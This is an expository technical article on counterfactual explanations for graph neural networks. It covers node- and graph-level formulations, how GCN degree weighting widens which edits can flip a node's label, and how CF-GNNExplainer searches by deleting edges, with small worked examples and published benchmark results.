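# Node-level and graph-level counterfactual explanations for graph neural networks

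## Graphs, predictions and counterfactual explanations

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that link pairs of them, such as atoms and their chemical bonds, people and their friendships, or papers and their citations. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining it with its neighbours' representations. It uses these representations to predict a label for a single node or the whole graph. As with most neural networks, the prediction comes without a reason that a person could check.

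A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input graph that changes the prediction. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, give the example of a bank customer whose credit card application is rejected. A conventional explanation might be that the customer's credit score was too low, whereas a counterfactual explanation would identify the smallest change, such as a change in the customer's transactions with others, that would have led to approval.

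Software stores a graph with $n$ nodes as two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge links nodes $i$ and $j$ and $A_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. Each of the $n$ rows of the feature matrix $X$ holds the numbers that describe one node.

Predicting the topic of a paper in a citation network is the standard example of node classification. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used the Cora network, which has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper's row in $X$ has 1,433 entries recording which words the paper uses, and the model must assign the paper to one of seven topics. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of the citations, which makes $A$ symmetric, and trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic.

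Graph classification gives one label to an entire graph. For example, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, use the Mutag dataset, which has 4,337 molecules of about 30 atoms each. The model predicts whether each molecule is mutagenic, meaning it causes genetic mutations.

Cora is a single graph with 2,708 predictions, one for each paper, while Mutag is 4,337 separate molecule graphs with one prediction each. Editing one molecule leaves the others unchanged, but any edit to Cora changes the graph that every paper's predicted label depends on.

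### From neighbours to labels

A GNN works in layers. Each node $v$ starts with its own features, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$, and every layer then updates its representation from the previous one and those of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write the general form of layer $l$ as

$$h_v^{(l)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\right)\right).$$

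This scheme is usually called message passing, a name that goes back to Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017). *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* showed that at least eight earlier models fit one such framework. After $L$ layers, a node's representation can carry information from nodes up to $L$ edges away, a region called the node's receptive field.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the version that most work on node-level explanations uses. It updates all nodes at once:

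$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

Here $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a loop added at every node, so that each node keeps some of its own information. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, counting those loops, $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Neighbour $u$ contributes to node $v$ with weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are their entries in $\tilde{D}$. Xu and colleagues describe the GCN more loosely, as a plain average over the node and its neighbours. This omits the neighbour's degree, which matters once edges are removed.

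The two tasks differ only after the last layer. For node classification, the GCN applies a softmax to each row of its output to turn it into class probabilities. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) denotes the result by a matrix $Z$ with one row per node. The predicted label of node $v$ is the class with the highest probability in row $Z_v$.

For graph classification, a readout first merges all the rows into one vector:

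$$h_G = \text{READOUT}\left(\{h_v^{(L)} : v \in G\}\right).$$

According to *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (2023), the readout is typically a sum, mean or maximum over all nodes, though more elaborate functions exist. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it must not depend on the order of the nodes, since the numbering of the atoms in a molecule is arbitrary. A classifier then turns $h_G$ into the label of the graph.

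A made-up example with three papers shows both node-level and graph-level prediction. Paper *b* is linked by citation to *a* and *c*. Each paper has a single feature, which is positive if its wording suggests biology and negative if it suggests physics. The features are 2 for *a*, −4 for *b* and 2.4 for *c*. The model is a one-layer GCN with no nonlinearity and a learned weight of 1, and the sign of its output decides the label. With self-loops included, the degrees are 2, 3 and 2. The output for *a* therefore weights its own feature by 1/2 and that of *b* by $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$, which gives $1 - 1.63 = -0.63$. The model labels *a* as physics, despite its biological wording, because of its link to *b*. The same calculation gives 0.46 for *b* and −0.43 for *c*. If the three papers are instead treated as one graph with one label, a sum readout gives −0.60, so the model labels the graph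 as physics.

### Factual and counterfactual explanations

Most early explanation methods for GNNs were factual. A factual explanation is a part of the graph that is enough on its own for the model to predict the same label. The best-known method, *GNNExplainer* (2019), looks for the subgraph, up to a fixed size, and the subset of features that share the most information with the prediction. A counterfactual explanation instead describes what would have to change for the model to predict a different label.

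Tan and colleagues formalize the difference between factual and counterfactual explanations with two masks, matrices of zeros and ones that mark the edges ($M$) and features ($F$) belonging to the explanation. A factual explanation must satisfy $f(A \odot M,\ X \odot F) = f(A, X)$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, so the marked part is sufficient for the prediction. A counterfactual explanation must satisfy $f(A - A \odot M,\ X - X \odot F) \neq f(A, X)$, so removing the marked part changes the prediction, and Tan and colleagues call that part necessary.

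Their example is a mutagenic molecule that contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. The factual explanation covers this structure but also includes edges from other carbon rings, since extra edges do not reduce sufficiency. The counterfactual explanation consists of just three edges. Removing them breaks up the structure and flips the predicted label, but they do not show a chemist everything that made the molecule mutagenic.

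The same pattern appears in their comparison of GNNExplainer with CF-GNNExplainer, an early counterfactual method that deletes edges. They used a subset of Mutag in which the nitrobenzene structure determines the label. GNNExplainer's subgraphs, set at 15 edges, preserved the prediction on their own in 97% of cases, and removing them changed it in 72%. CF-GNNExplainer marked about eight edges per molecule. Removing those edges changed the prediction in 96% of cases, but keeping only those edges preserved it in just 7%.

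On the citation network CiteSeer, where the target is a single paper, the gap was far smaller, with GNNExplainer scoring 90% and 67% and CF-GNNExplainer scoring 82% and 70%. This may be because each paper there has only about three links on average, which leaves less room for the two methods' explanations to differ.

Masks of this kind can only remove parts of the graph. More generally, a counterfactual is any edited graph that gets a different label, and the edit may also add an edge or change a feature. No subgraph of the original can contain an added edge, so the factual and counterfactual approaches differ in more than how they divide the graph.

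### The two problems side by side

Large enough edits will change nearly any prediction, so a useful counterfactual has to stay close to the original. This requirement predates its use on graphs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal counterfactual as one that changes values as little as possible, making it the closest world in which the model's output is different.

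For a whole graph $G$ and a trained model $f$, De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, state the problem as a minimisation over edited graphs $G'$:

$$\min_{G'} \Delta(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G') \neq f(G),$$

where $\Delta$ measures the distance between the two graphs. For a node, the model takes the graph and the target node $v$ together, and the problem becomes

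$$\min_{G'} \Delta(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G', v) \neq f(G, v).$$

*A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) adds that $G'$ should still contain $v$, because otherwise nobody could see how the target's surroundings had changed. Zhang and colleagues replace the minimisation with a budget, looking for a change of at most $\kappa$ edges that flips the label of $v$.

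Some published definitions are narrower. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) defines the node-level counterfactual as a subgraph of $G$. Taken literally, this rules out added edges, although one of the explainers it tests on nodes does add them. The broader definition, which allows any edit, is the one to use here.

When there are more than two classes, "a different label" does not specify which one. Prado-Romero and colleagues therefore define a set of counterfactuals that contains the closest edited graphs for each alternative class. For a paper in Cora, which has seven topics, this means up to six separate searches.

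The three papers show how far apart the two problems can lie even on the same graph. This is what the model computes after each possible deletion of one edge:

| Graph | *a* | *b* | *c* | Sum readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.63 | 0.46 | −0.43 | −0.60 |
| Without *a*–*b* | 2.00 | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0.40 |
| Without *b*–*c* | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.40 | 0.40 |

If the target is the label of the whole graph, either deletion is a counterfactual of size one, and the two are equally good. If the target is paper *a*, only deleting *a*–*b* works. Deleting *b*–*c* changes the output for *a*, because it lowers *b*'s degree and so gives *b* more weight, but this strengthens the prediction that *a* is a physics paper.

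### The usual relaxation

With three nodes one can try every edit. With thousands one cannot, and the constraint itself is awkward to optimise, since a label either differs or does not and gives no hint of how close a candidate came. Most methods therefore fold the constraint into a loss, a single number that gradient descent can lower step by step. The common form comes from Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2022), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, who wrote it for nodes:

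$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}.$$

The prediction loss rewards candidates that move away from the original label, the distance loss penalises edits, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. De Sanctis and colleagues use the same form for whole graphs, with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \lVert A - A' \rVert + \lVert X - X' \rVert$, which counts changes to both edges and features. Lucic and colleagues only delete edges, and measure distance by the number deleted.

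Their prediction loss has a switch in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\mathbb{1}[f(v) = f(\bar{v})] \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}},$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the target in its edited surroundings. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 while the label is unchanged and 0 once it has flipped. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is $-\log p$, with $p$ the probability that the model still gives to the original label. As long as the label holds, the loss falls as $p$ falls. After the flip only the distance term remains, and it pulls the candidate back towards the original graph.

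Prado-Romero and colleagues correctly object that this loss admits the unchanged graph as a solution. The minus sign makes the problem worse than they suggest, because a counterfactual never has the lowest loss. For example, if the model gives the original label a probability of 0.9, the unchanged graph has a loss of $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$, whereas any counterfactual has a positive loss of $\beta$ times the number of deleted edges.

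The method still works because it uses the loss only to guide the search. At every step, CF-GNNExplainer passes the candidate graph to the model, checks whether the label has changed, and keeps the closest candidate so far that changes the label. It returns the last candidate it kept, but a smaller counterfactual may exist.

### Validity and explanation size

A search of this kind can also come back empty-handed. Validity is the share of cases in which an explainer finds at least one edit that changes the prediction. Villia and colleagues compute it over the input graphs in graph classification and over the nodes of the single input graph in node classification. Explanation size is the number of edits in the counterfactual. Villia and colleagues count only edges added or deleted, while Tan and colleagues also count features. (A third common score, fidelity, has several incompatible definitions.)

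Neither explanation size nor success rate means much without the other, because Villia and colleagues average size only over the cases in which the explainer succeeded. An explainer that fails on every hard case will therefore tend to have a small average explanation size. On a dataset of sentence graphs from Twitter, the method of Tan and colleagues needed 1.6 edits on average but found a counterfactual for only 1% of the graphs. GCFExplainer found one for every graph, with about 18 edits each.

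### What the node case adds

Research has focused more on whole graphs than on single nodes. Of the fifteen methods that Prado-Romero and colleagues tabulate, eight handle only graph classification, and five can explain a node's label. Moving from graphs to nodes changes the notation only slightly, from $f(G)$ to $f(G, v)$, but it raises questions that rarely come up when classifying a molecule.

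In graph classification, a sum or mean readout includes every node, so editing any bond in a molecule may affect its predicted label. In node classification, fewer edits can affect the prediction. Most citations in Cora, for example, are too far from a given paper to affect its predicted topic.

The edges and features that a counterfactual explanation may change depend on what its user can control. A chemist redesigning a molecule can alter any part of it. A rejected credit card applicant can change their own transactions but not those between two strangers, even if the model's decision depends on them.

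Changing one node's label can also change the labels of other nodes. Deleting the link between *a* and *b* moves *a* from physics to biology, as intended, but it also moves *b* from biology to physics. The problem statement for node *a* neither forbids nor penalizes that second change.

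## Which edits can change one node's label

A search for a node-level counterfactual can skip every edit too far from the target node to affect it. These edits are easy to identify for node features, but edges require more care because some GNNs weight messages by node degree.

### How far features and edges reach

In a GNN with $L$ layers, the last layer computes the representation of the target node $v$ from the previous representations of $v$ and its neighbours. The output of the layer before it therefore matters only at those nodes, and the output of the layer before that matters only at nodes within two hops. In general, the output of layer $l$ matters only at nodes within $L-l$ hops of $v$. For the first layer, these are the nodes within $L-1$ hops. It computes their representations from their own features and those of their neighbours, so it uses the features of every node within $L$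 hops of $v$.

*Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) writes this receptive field as

$$\mathbb{B}^{(L)}(v) = \{u : d(u, v) \leq L\},$$

where $d(u,v)$ is the length of the shortest path from $u$ to $v$. Changing the features of a node outside this set leaves the output for $v$ exactly as it was. In a directed graph the path must run from $u$ to $v$, so $u$ may influence $v$ without $v$ influencing $u$.

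Under plain averaging, a node takes the mean of its own representation and its neighbours', so the weight of each message depends only on how many neighbours the receiving node has. An edge can therefore affect the target's label only if it carries a message to a node within $L-1$ hops of the target, so at least one of its endpoints must lie that close. The same holds for graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental GNN Embedding Computation on Streaming Graphs*, write those weights as a softmax over the receiving node's own neighbours, so the sender's other links do not affect them.

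In an $L$-layer GCN, every edge that touches a node $L$ hops from the target can affect the target's label, even if the edge's other end is at hop $L+1$, whose features never reach the target. This is because the message weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ depends on the degrees of both the sender $u$ and the receiver $v$. In the first layer, nodes at hop $L-1$ receive messages from nodes at hop $L$, and the weights of those messages depend on how many edges the hop-$L$ nodes have.

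| Position of the edge's two endpoints | Plain averaging | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Hop $L-1$ and hop $L$ | Counts | Counts |
| Both at hop $L$ | No effect | Counts |
| Hop $L$ and hop $L+1$ | No effect | Counts |
| Both at hop $L+1$ or beyond | No effect | No effect |

The same complication arises in keeping GNN outputs up to date as graphs change. Wang and colleagues point out that a GCN's degree weights look constant but change with the graph, so an update spreads to all the edges of a neighbour. Earlier systems could update sums, minima and maxima incrementally, but for GCNs they recomputed full neighbourhoods.

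### A flip from outside the neighbourhood

The extra hop can determine a node's label. For example, three nodes form a path, $v$–$u$–$w$, and the model is a one-layer GCN with self-loops, no nonlinearity and a learned weight of 1. Node $u$ has a feature of 1 and the other two have 0. The model labels a node "yes" if its output is above 0.45 and "no" otherwise.

Counting self-loops, $v$ has degree 2 and $u$ has degree 3, so the output for $v$ is $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.408$ and its label is "no". Deleting $u$–$w$ lowers the degree of $u$ to 2. This raises the output for $v$ to $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ and flips its label to "yes", although the deleted edge is not connected to $v$. The model has one layer and $w$ is two hops from $v$, so the feature of $w$ does not affect the result.

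Deleting $v$–$u$, the only edge that $v$ has, leaves $v$ with just its own feature of 0, so its label stays "no". Deleting both edges has the same result, so removing $u$–$w$ alone is the only deletion that changes $v$'s label.

Banihashem, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation*, use a formula that covers both kinds of weighting. A message from $u$ to $v$ gets the weight

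$$w_{vu} = d_v^{-\beta}\, d_u^{\beta-1}, \qquad 0 \leq \beta \leq 1.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives plain averaging, and $\beta = 1/2$ gives the GCN. On the path, the weight after the deletion is 0.5 for any $\beta$, since both degrees are then 2. Before the deletion, it is 0.5 for $\beta = 1$, 0.408 for $\beta = 1/2$, and 0.333 for $\beta = 0$, where only the sender's degree matters. The deletion therefore changes the weight unless $\beta = 1$. With the threshold at 0.45, the label flips for every $\beta$ below about 0.74.

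The effect is large here because $u$ has few edges. In a GCN, removing one edge from a sender of degree $d$ multiplies the weight of its messages by $\sqrt{d/(d-1)}$, an increase of 22% for $d = 3$, 12% for $d = 5$ and 0.5% for $d = 101$. The effect shrinks further with depth. If every node in a two-layer GCN has four links and a self-loop, a message that starts two hops away reaches the target along a single path with a weight of $1/25 = 0.04$. Deleting an edge on the far side of the sender raises the weight to only 0.045. Such an edit will mostly matter for targets already close to changing label.

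Deleting an outer edge always strengthens the sender's message, and adding one always weakens it. For example, linking $u$ to a fourth node would lower the output for $v$ from 0.408 to $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.354$.

### Where to cut the graph

Explainers for node labels usually search only a subgraph around the target. For CF-GNNExplainer, Lucic and colleagues describe this subgraph as the nodes and edges within $L$ hops of the target, and treat all other nodes as irrelevant to its representation. This is correct for node features, but in a GCN, edges one hop further out can also affect the target's representation.

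On the path, the one-hop subgraph of $v$ contains only the edge $v$–$u$. A search confined to it would find no counterfactual, although one exists with a single edit. A second problem is that the formula of Lucic and colleagues computes degrees inside the subgraph, where $u$ has lost its link to $w$. Applied literally, it gives $v$ an output of 0.5 instead of 0.408, so the explainer would start from the wrong label. An implementation can avoid this by keeping the degrees from the full graph or by using a larger subgraph.

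ATEX-CF, which both adds and deletes edges, uses the $(L+1)$-hop subgraph. Zhang and colleagues give the general reason that the extra hop brings in everything that can influence the target indirectly. A more specific reason is that the degree weights depend on node degrees, and with $L+1$ hops every node at hop $L$ keeps all its edges and therefore its correct degree. The subgraph includes slightly more candidates for deletion than necessary, because edges between two nodes at hop $L+1$ have no effect.

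Comparing the model's outputs for the target node on the full graph and on the subgraph, before making any edit, reveals a subgraph that was cut too small.

### How many candidates remain

Locality helps a search more on some graphs than on others. Lucic and colleagues report neighbourhood sizes for a three-layer GCN on three artificial graphs. Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with six-node rings attached, Tree-Grid is a binary tree with three-by-three grids attached, and BA-Shapes attaches five-node "houses" to a random graph in which a few nodes have very many links.

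| Graph | Nodes in total | Nodes in an average neighbourhood | Share of all nodes | Edges in an average neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 871 | 19.12 | 2.2% | 18.99 |
| Tree-Grid | 1,231 | 30.69 | 2.5% | 33.94 |
| BA-Shapes | 700 | 304.40 | 43% | 1,106.24 |

BA-Shapes is the smallest of the three graphs but has by far the largest neighbourhoods, because three hops from almost any node are enough to pass through a well-connected one. A larger neighbourhood gives an explainer more combinations of edits to choose from, and the difference grows quickly with the number of edits. For two edge deletions, there are 171 combinations in a neighbourhood with 19 edges and more than 611,000 in one with 1,106.

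Zhang and colleagues estimate that a four-hop subgraph contains roughly 100 to 300 papers in Cora and 500 to 1,000 in ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers. They give only 50 to 100 nodes for BA-Shapes, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 304 nodes within three hops, so these estimates deserve some caution.

Wang and colleagues started from the edits and measured how much of the graph those edits affected. Updating 0.1% of a graph's edges at once typically affected 2.5% to 15% of the graph.

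Allowing added edges makes the search much larger, because any two unlinked nodes could be linked. Cora's 2,708 papers form 3,665,278 pairs, of which only 5,429 are citation links. Only 2,707 pairs include the target node, so an explainer that edits only the target's links has about 1,350 times fewer single edits to try. For two edits, it has 3.7 million combinations to try instead of 6.7 trillion.

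Between these two extremes lies the set of pairs that can affect the target at all. For a GCN, at least one node of the pair must be within $L$ hops. If $m$ of the $n$ nodes are that close, counting the target itself, the number of such pairs is

$$m(n-m) + \frac{m(m-1)}{2}.$$

If 30 papers in Cora lie within two hops of the target, a two-layer GCN leaves 80,775 node pairs to consider, about 2% of the total. Editing many of these pairs can only change a node's degree. An added edge can carry a new message to the target only if it includes the target or one of its neighbours. If the target has four neighbours, 13,525 pairs meet this condition.

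The number of possible feature edits is similarly large. Each paper in Cora has 1,433 word indicators, so there are 1,433 possible single changes to the target's own features, 42,990 within a neighbourhood of 30 papers and nearly 3.9 million in the whole network.

### Why added edges escape the neighbourhood

Deleting an edge can only lengthen paths, so removing one that had no effect on the target changes nothing, and the only deletions worth trying are in the target's original neighbourhood. Adding an edge, however, can shorten paths. Linking the target to a node ten hops away puts that node one hop away, and in a two-layer model its neighbours' features also reach the target. A useful new edge must have one end near the target, but the other end can be anywhere, so ATEX-CF takes its candidates for addition from outside the local subgraph.

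*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) defines the receptive field of a node $n$ as a set of rows of $X$ and entries of $A$ such that the prediction for $n$ cannot change as long as those data stay the same. Since an attacker may add edges that enlarge the field, the set includes everything that could influence $n$ in any of the allowed edited graphs. If the rules allow even one new edge between any two nodes, the receptive field in a model with at least one layer includes the features of every node in the graph.

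Edits that change only features leave a node's receptive field unchanged, which makes locality very useful. Schuchardt and colleagues use it to prove that predictions are robust, meaning that no set of edits up to a given size can change them. Earlier proofs treated each node separately, which let an attacker use a different edited graph for each one. Schuchardt and colleagues require a single edited graph and count, for each node, only the edits inside its receptive field. On CiteSeer, this raised the average number of feature changes they could guarantee against from 7 to 351.

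Edits can also depend on one another. An edit at a distant node may affect the target only after an added edge brings that node into range. Zhang and colleagues describe a sequence of two additions and a deletion in which the other two edits may have no effect without the first addition. Testing edits one at a time and discarding those that have no effect would miss such combinations.

### When the label belongs to the whole graph

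A graph-level explainer cannot limit its search to one node's neighbourhood, because the readout combines all nodes. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) therefore allows the explanation to be any small subset of the input graph's edges. A maximum readout is less sensitive to edits than a sum or mean, since an edit affects it only by changing the largest value in some coordinate.

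The price of this wider reach is dilution. Tan and colleagues compute the representation of a graph as the average over its nodes:

$$h_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} h_u^{(L)}.$$

An edit that changes one node's final representation by $\delta$ moves $h_G$ by $\delta/n$. Most edits change the representations of several nodes, so $h_G$ moves by the sum of those changes divided by $n$.

In the path $v$–$u$–$w$, deleting $u$–$w$ raises the output for $v$ by 0.092 and lowers the sum of the three nodes' outputs from 1.15 to 1. If the path is a separate component of a larger graph, the change for $v$ is 0.092 regardless of the graph's size. But the drop in the mean over all nodes shrinks from 0.05 in a graph of three nodes to 0.005 in one of 30, about the size of a molecule in Mutag, and to 0.00006 in one as large as Cora.

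Dilution is therefore mild for small molecules, where a few layers of message passing connect much of the graph. In a large graph with mean pooling, a single edit will rarely change the prediction unless it was close to the decision boundary to begin with. A sum readout doesn't divide by the number of nodes, but in a large graph the sum may be much further from the boundary.

### Models without locality

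All of this assumes that in each layer a node receives information only from its neighbours. *InkStream* (2023), a method for updating GNN outputs after edges change, makes a similar assumption and excludes operations that break it, including graph normalisation and batch normalisation. Graph normalisation rescales each node's representation using the mean and spread over all nodes, so a change at one node shifts the others, even those with no path to it. Batch normalisation has this effect only if the model recomputes its statistics on the edited graph. Many models instead use statistics stored during training, so the assumption still holds.

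Some models add a virtual node, an artificial node linked to every real one. The hop-counting rules still hold for these models, but they rule out few edits because any two real nodes are at most two hops apart. With two layers, the features of every node reach the target. In a two-layer GCN, every edge also affects the target because the GCN weights messages by node degree. With plain averaging, distant edges affect the target only if the model has at least three layers.

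Reaching the target is different from having much influence on it. Suppose a two-layer GCN without nonlinearities runs on Cora with a virtual node, whose degree is 2,709 with its self-loop. A typical paper has degree 6, counting four citation links, the self-loop and the link to the virtual node. The feature of a distant paper then reaches the target with a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{6 \cdot 2709}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2709 \cdot 6}} = \frac{1}{16{,}254} \approx 0.00006.$$

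A path through an ordinary paper of degree 6 would give 1/36, about 450 times as much. With learned weights of 1, moving the target's output by 0.05 through the virtual node would require changing the features of more than 800 distant papers by 1 each. The virtual node dilutes each contribution much as mean pooling does, so in this example a small counterfactual would still most likely be near the target.

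The model of Banihashem and colleagues repeats its update until the values stop changing, rather than using a fixed number of layers, so an edit can influence every node that has a path to it. Each step multiplies incoming values by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the activation function cannot enlarge differences. Apart from factors that depend on node degrees, influence therefore fades at least as fast as $(1-\alpha)^k$ over $k$ hops. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound is still 35% after ten hops, so searching only within two or three hops could miss edits that change the label.

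With global attention, an edit to one distant node can change the target's label, because each node takes a weighted average over all nodes in the graph. The weights come from a softmax over learned scores. If all scores are equal, each of Cora's 2,708 papers gets a weight of 1/2,708, as in mean pooling. But if one distant paper's score is 8 higher and the others stay equal, its weight is $e^8/(e^8 + 2707) \approx 0.52$. That paper then contributes more than half of the target's new representation, and a small change to its features could flip the target's label even if no path connects the two.

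Edges behave differently in these models. If the attention scores depend only on features, and those do not encode the graph's structure, then no edge edit has any effect on a model made up of attention layers alone. Put one message-passing layer before the attention layer, and every edge in the graph becomes a candidate, because it can alter the representation of a node to which the target attends. (The Graph Transformer on which Zhang and colleagues test ATEX-CF is not a model of this kind, despite its name. In their formula, the softmax runs only over a node's neighbours, so locality holds.)

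For a model with global attention, extending the subgraph by one hop is not enough to preserve the target's original output. Removing distant nodes changes the softmax, so the output can differ even before the explainer edits anything. The explainer has to run the model on the full graph for each candidate, as it would for a graph-level label, but with no guarantee that distant nodes have little effect.

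## Deleting edges around the target

The simplest way to look for a counterfactual in a node's neighbourhood is to delete edges until the label changes. Lucic and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 with CF-GNNExplainer. Counterfactual methods for tables, images and text were common by then, but hardly any existed for graphs. RCExplainer and CF², two methods built mainly for whole graphs, also have node-level versions that search for edges to remove.

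### How CF-GNNExplainer searches

CF-GNNExplainer adapts a technique for shrinking neural networks, which learns a mask of zeros and ones over a network's weights and drops the weights marked zero. Lucic and colleagues leave the weights alone and put the mask over the edges instead. For a target $v$ whose neighbourhood has the adjacency matrix $A_v$, the search works like this:

1. Create a matrix $\hat{P}$ of the same size as $A_v$, with every entry set to 1.
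2. Apply the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ to each entry. Round results of 0.5 or more up to 1 and the rest down to 0, which gives the mask $P$.
3. Multiply $P$ and $A_v$ entry by entry. A zero in $P$ deletes an edge. Where $A_v$ has no edge, the mask has no effect.
4. Run the trained model on the result, with its weights frozen. If the label has changed and no earlier success deleted fewer edges, store this candidate.
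5. Compute the loss, adjust $\hat{P}$ along its gradient and go back to step 2.

The method keeps every edge in the first round, because $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. It deletes an edge when the edge's entry in $\hat{P}$ falls below 0 and restores it if the entry rises above 0 again. In an undirected graph, both matrix entries for an edge share a single value. After a fixed number of rounds, the method returns the stored candidate, if there is one.

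With $p$ for the probability of the original label and $k$ for the number of deleted edges, the loss introduced earlier becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \log p + \beta k & \text{while the label is unchanged,} \\ \beta k & \text{once it has flipped.} \end{cases}$$

The rounding in step 2 is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no direction. Lucic and colleagues therefore take the gradient with respect to $\hat{P}$, not $P$. (Anyone implementing the method should check the signs. The published pseudocode adds the gradient, although minimising the loss requires subtracting it. Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same method, also omits the minus sign from the formula for the prediction loss.)

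In the three-paper example from the start, paper *a* has an output of −0.63, and the search has to make it positive. If each edge can take any strength between 0 and 1, slightly weakening *a*–*b* raises the output at a rate of 1.45 per unit of strength, while weakening *b*–*c* lowers it at a rate of 0.27. The search therefore lowers the entry for *a*–*b*, which is the right edge to delete. Deleting it raises the output by 2.63, so the gradient's estimate of 1.45 is too low by almost half.

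The prediction term has to switch off after a flip because $\log p$ has no lower limit. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and a candidate has already flipped the label, with $p = 0.4$. If deleting one more edge lowered $p$ to 0.2, $\log p$ would fall by 0.69 while the distance term rose by only 0.5. If the prediction term stayed on, the search would choose the larger explanation even though the smaller one already flips the label.

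The mask does not cover self-loops. In a one-layer GCN, the target's class scores after the edit are

$$z_v = \left(\frac{x_v}{\bar{d}_v} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \frac{P_{vu}\, x_u}{\sqrt{\bar{d}_v \bar{d}_u}}\right) W,$$

where $\bar{d}$ is a node's degree after the deletions, counting its loop. The first term comes from the target's own loop, and no mask entry appears in it. Lucic and colleagues want every node's update to include its own previous representation. There are other good reasons to protect the loops. They belong to the model's formula and not to the data, so deleting one would not correspond to any change in a citation network. A node that lost its loop along with all its edges would also have a degree of zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

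Confident predictions are harder to change with this method. With two classes, the gradient of $\log p$ is proportional to $1-p$, so, other things being equal, the mask moves ten times more slowly at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.9$. A mask entry must fall from 1 to below 0 before the graph changes, so the search may run out of rounds first.

Lucic and colleagues used 500 rounds, a learning rate of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the settings that produced the most counterfactuals. The running time grows with the number of rounds and the square of the number of nodes in the neighbourhood. The mask for an average neighbourhood has about 370 entries in Tree-Cycles and about 93,000 in BA-Shapes.

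### Graphs with planted answers

Lucic and colleagues knew of no real node classification dataset with known correct explanations, so they used Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and BA-Shapes, the artificial graphs described earlier, which come from *GNNExplainer*. Each consists of a base graph and its attached motifs (the rings, grids or houses), plus some random extra edges. BA-Shapes has 80 houses on a base of 300 nodes, and the model must distinguish the top, middle and bottom of a house from the base. In Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, it only has to decide whether a node belongs to a motif. (*GNNExplainer* describes 80 rings in Tree-Cycles, but the 871 nodes that later papers report fit a tree of 511 nodes with 60 rings.)

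The nodes have no features, so the model can distinguish them only by their position in the graph. This suits a method that edits only edges. The correct explanation for a motif's nodes is the set of edges in that motif, which is six edges for a ring or a house and twelve for a grid.

Lucic and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN on each graph, with a test accuracy of at least 87%, and then searched for a counterfactual for each test node. They counted an explanation as accurate if every deleted edge lay inside a motif. They computed explanation accuracy only for nodes that the model had placed in a motif, because the others have no known correct explanation. Their "fidelity", listed in the table as "label unchanged", is the share of nodes whose label did not change, so lower is better.

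| Graph | Method | Label unchanged | Edges deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | CF-GNNExplainer | 21% | 2.09 | 94% |
| | Random deletion | 0% | 4.70 | 63% |
| | Remove all neighbours | 46% | 2.11 | – |
| Tree-Grid | CF-GNNExplainer | 7% | 1.47 | 96% |
| | Random deletion | 0% | 9.06 | 77% |
| | Remove all neighbours | 61% | 2.27 | – |
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 39% | 2.39 | 96% |
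| | Random deletion | 0% | 503.31 | 17% |
| | Remove all neighbours | 21% | 10.56 | 99% |

When CF-GNNExplainer succeeds, it deletes very few edges. This is most impressive on BA-Shapes, where the average neighbourhood has more than 1,100 edges. However, the accuracy score is lenient, because a single deleted edge counts as a fully accurate explanation if it is anywhere in a twelve-edge grid.

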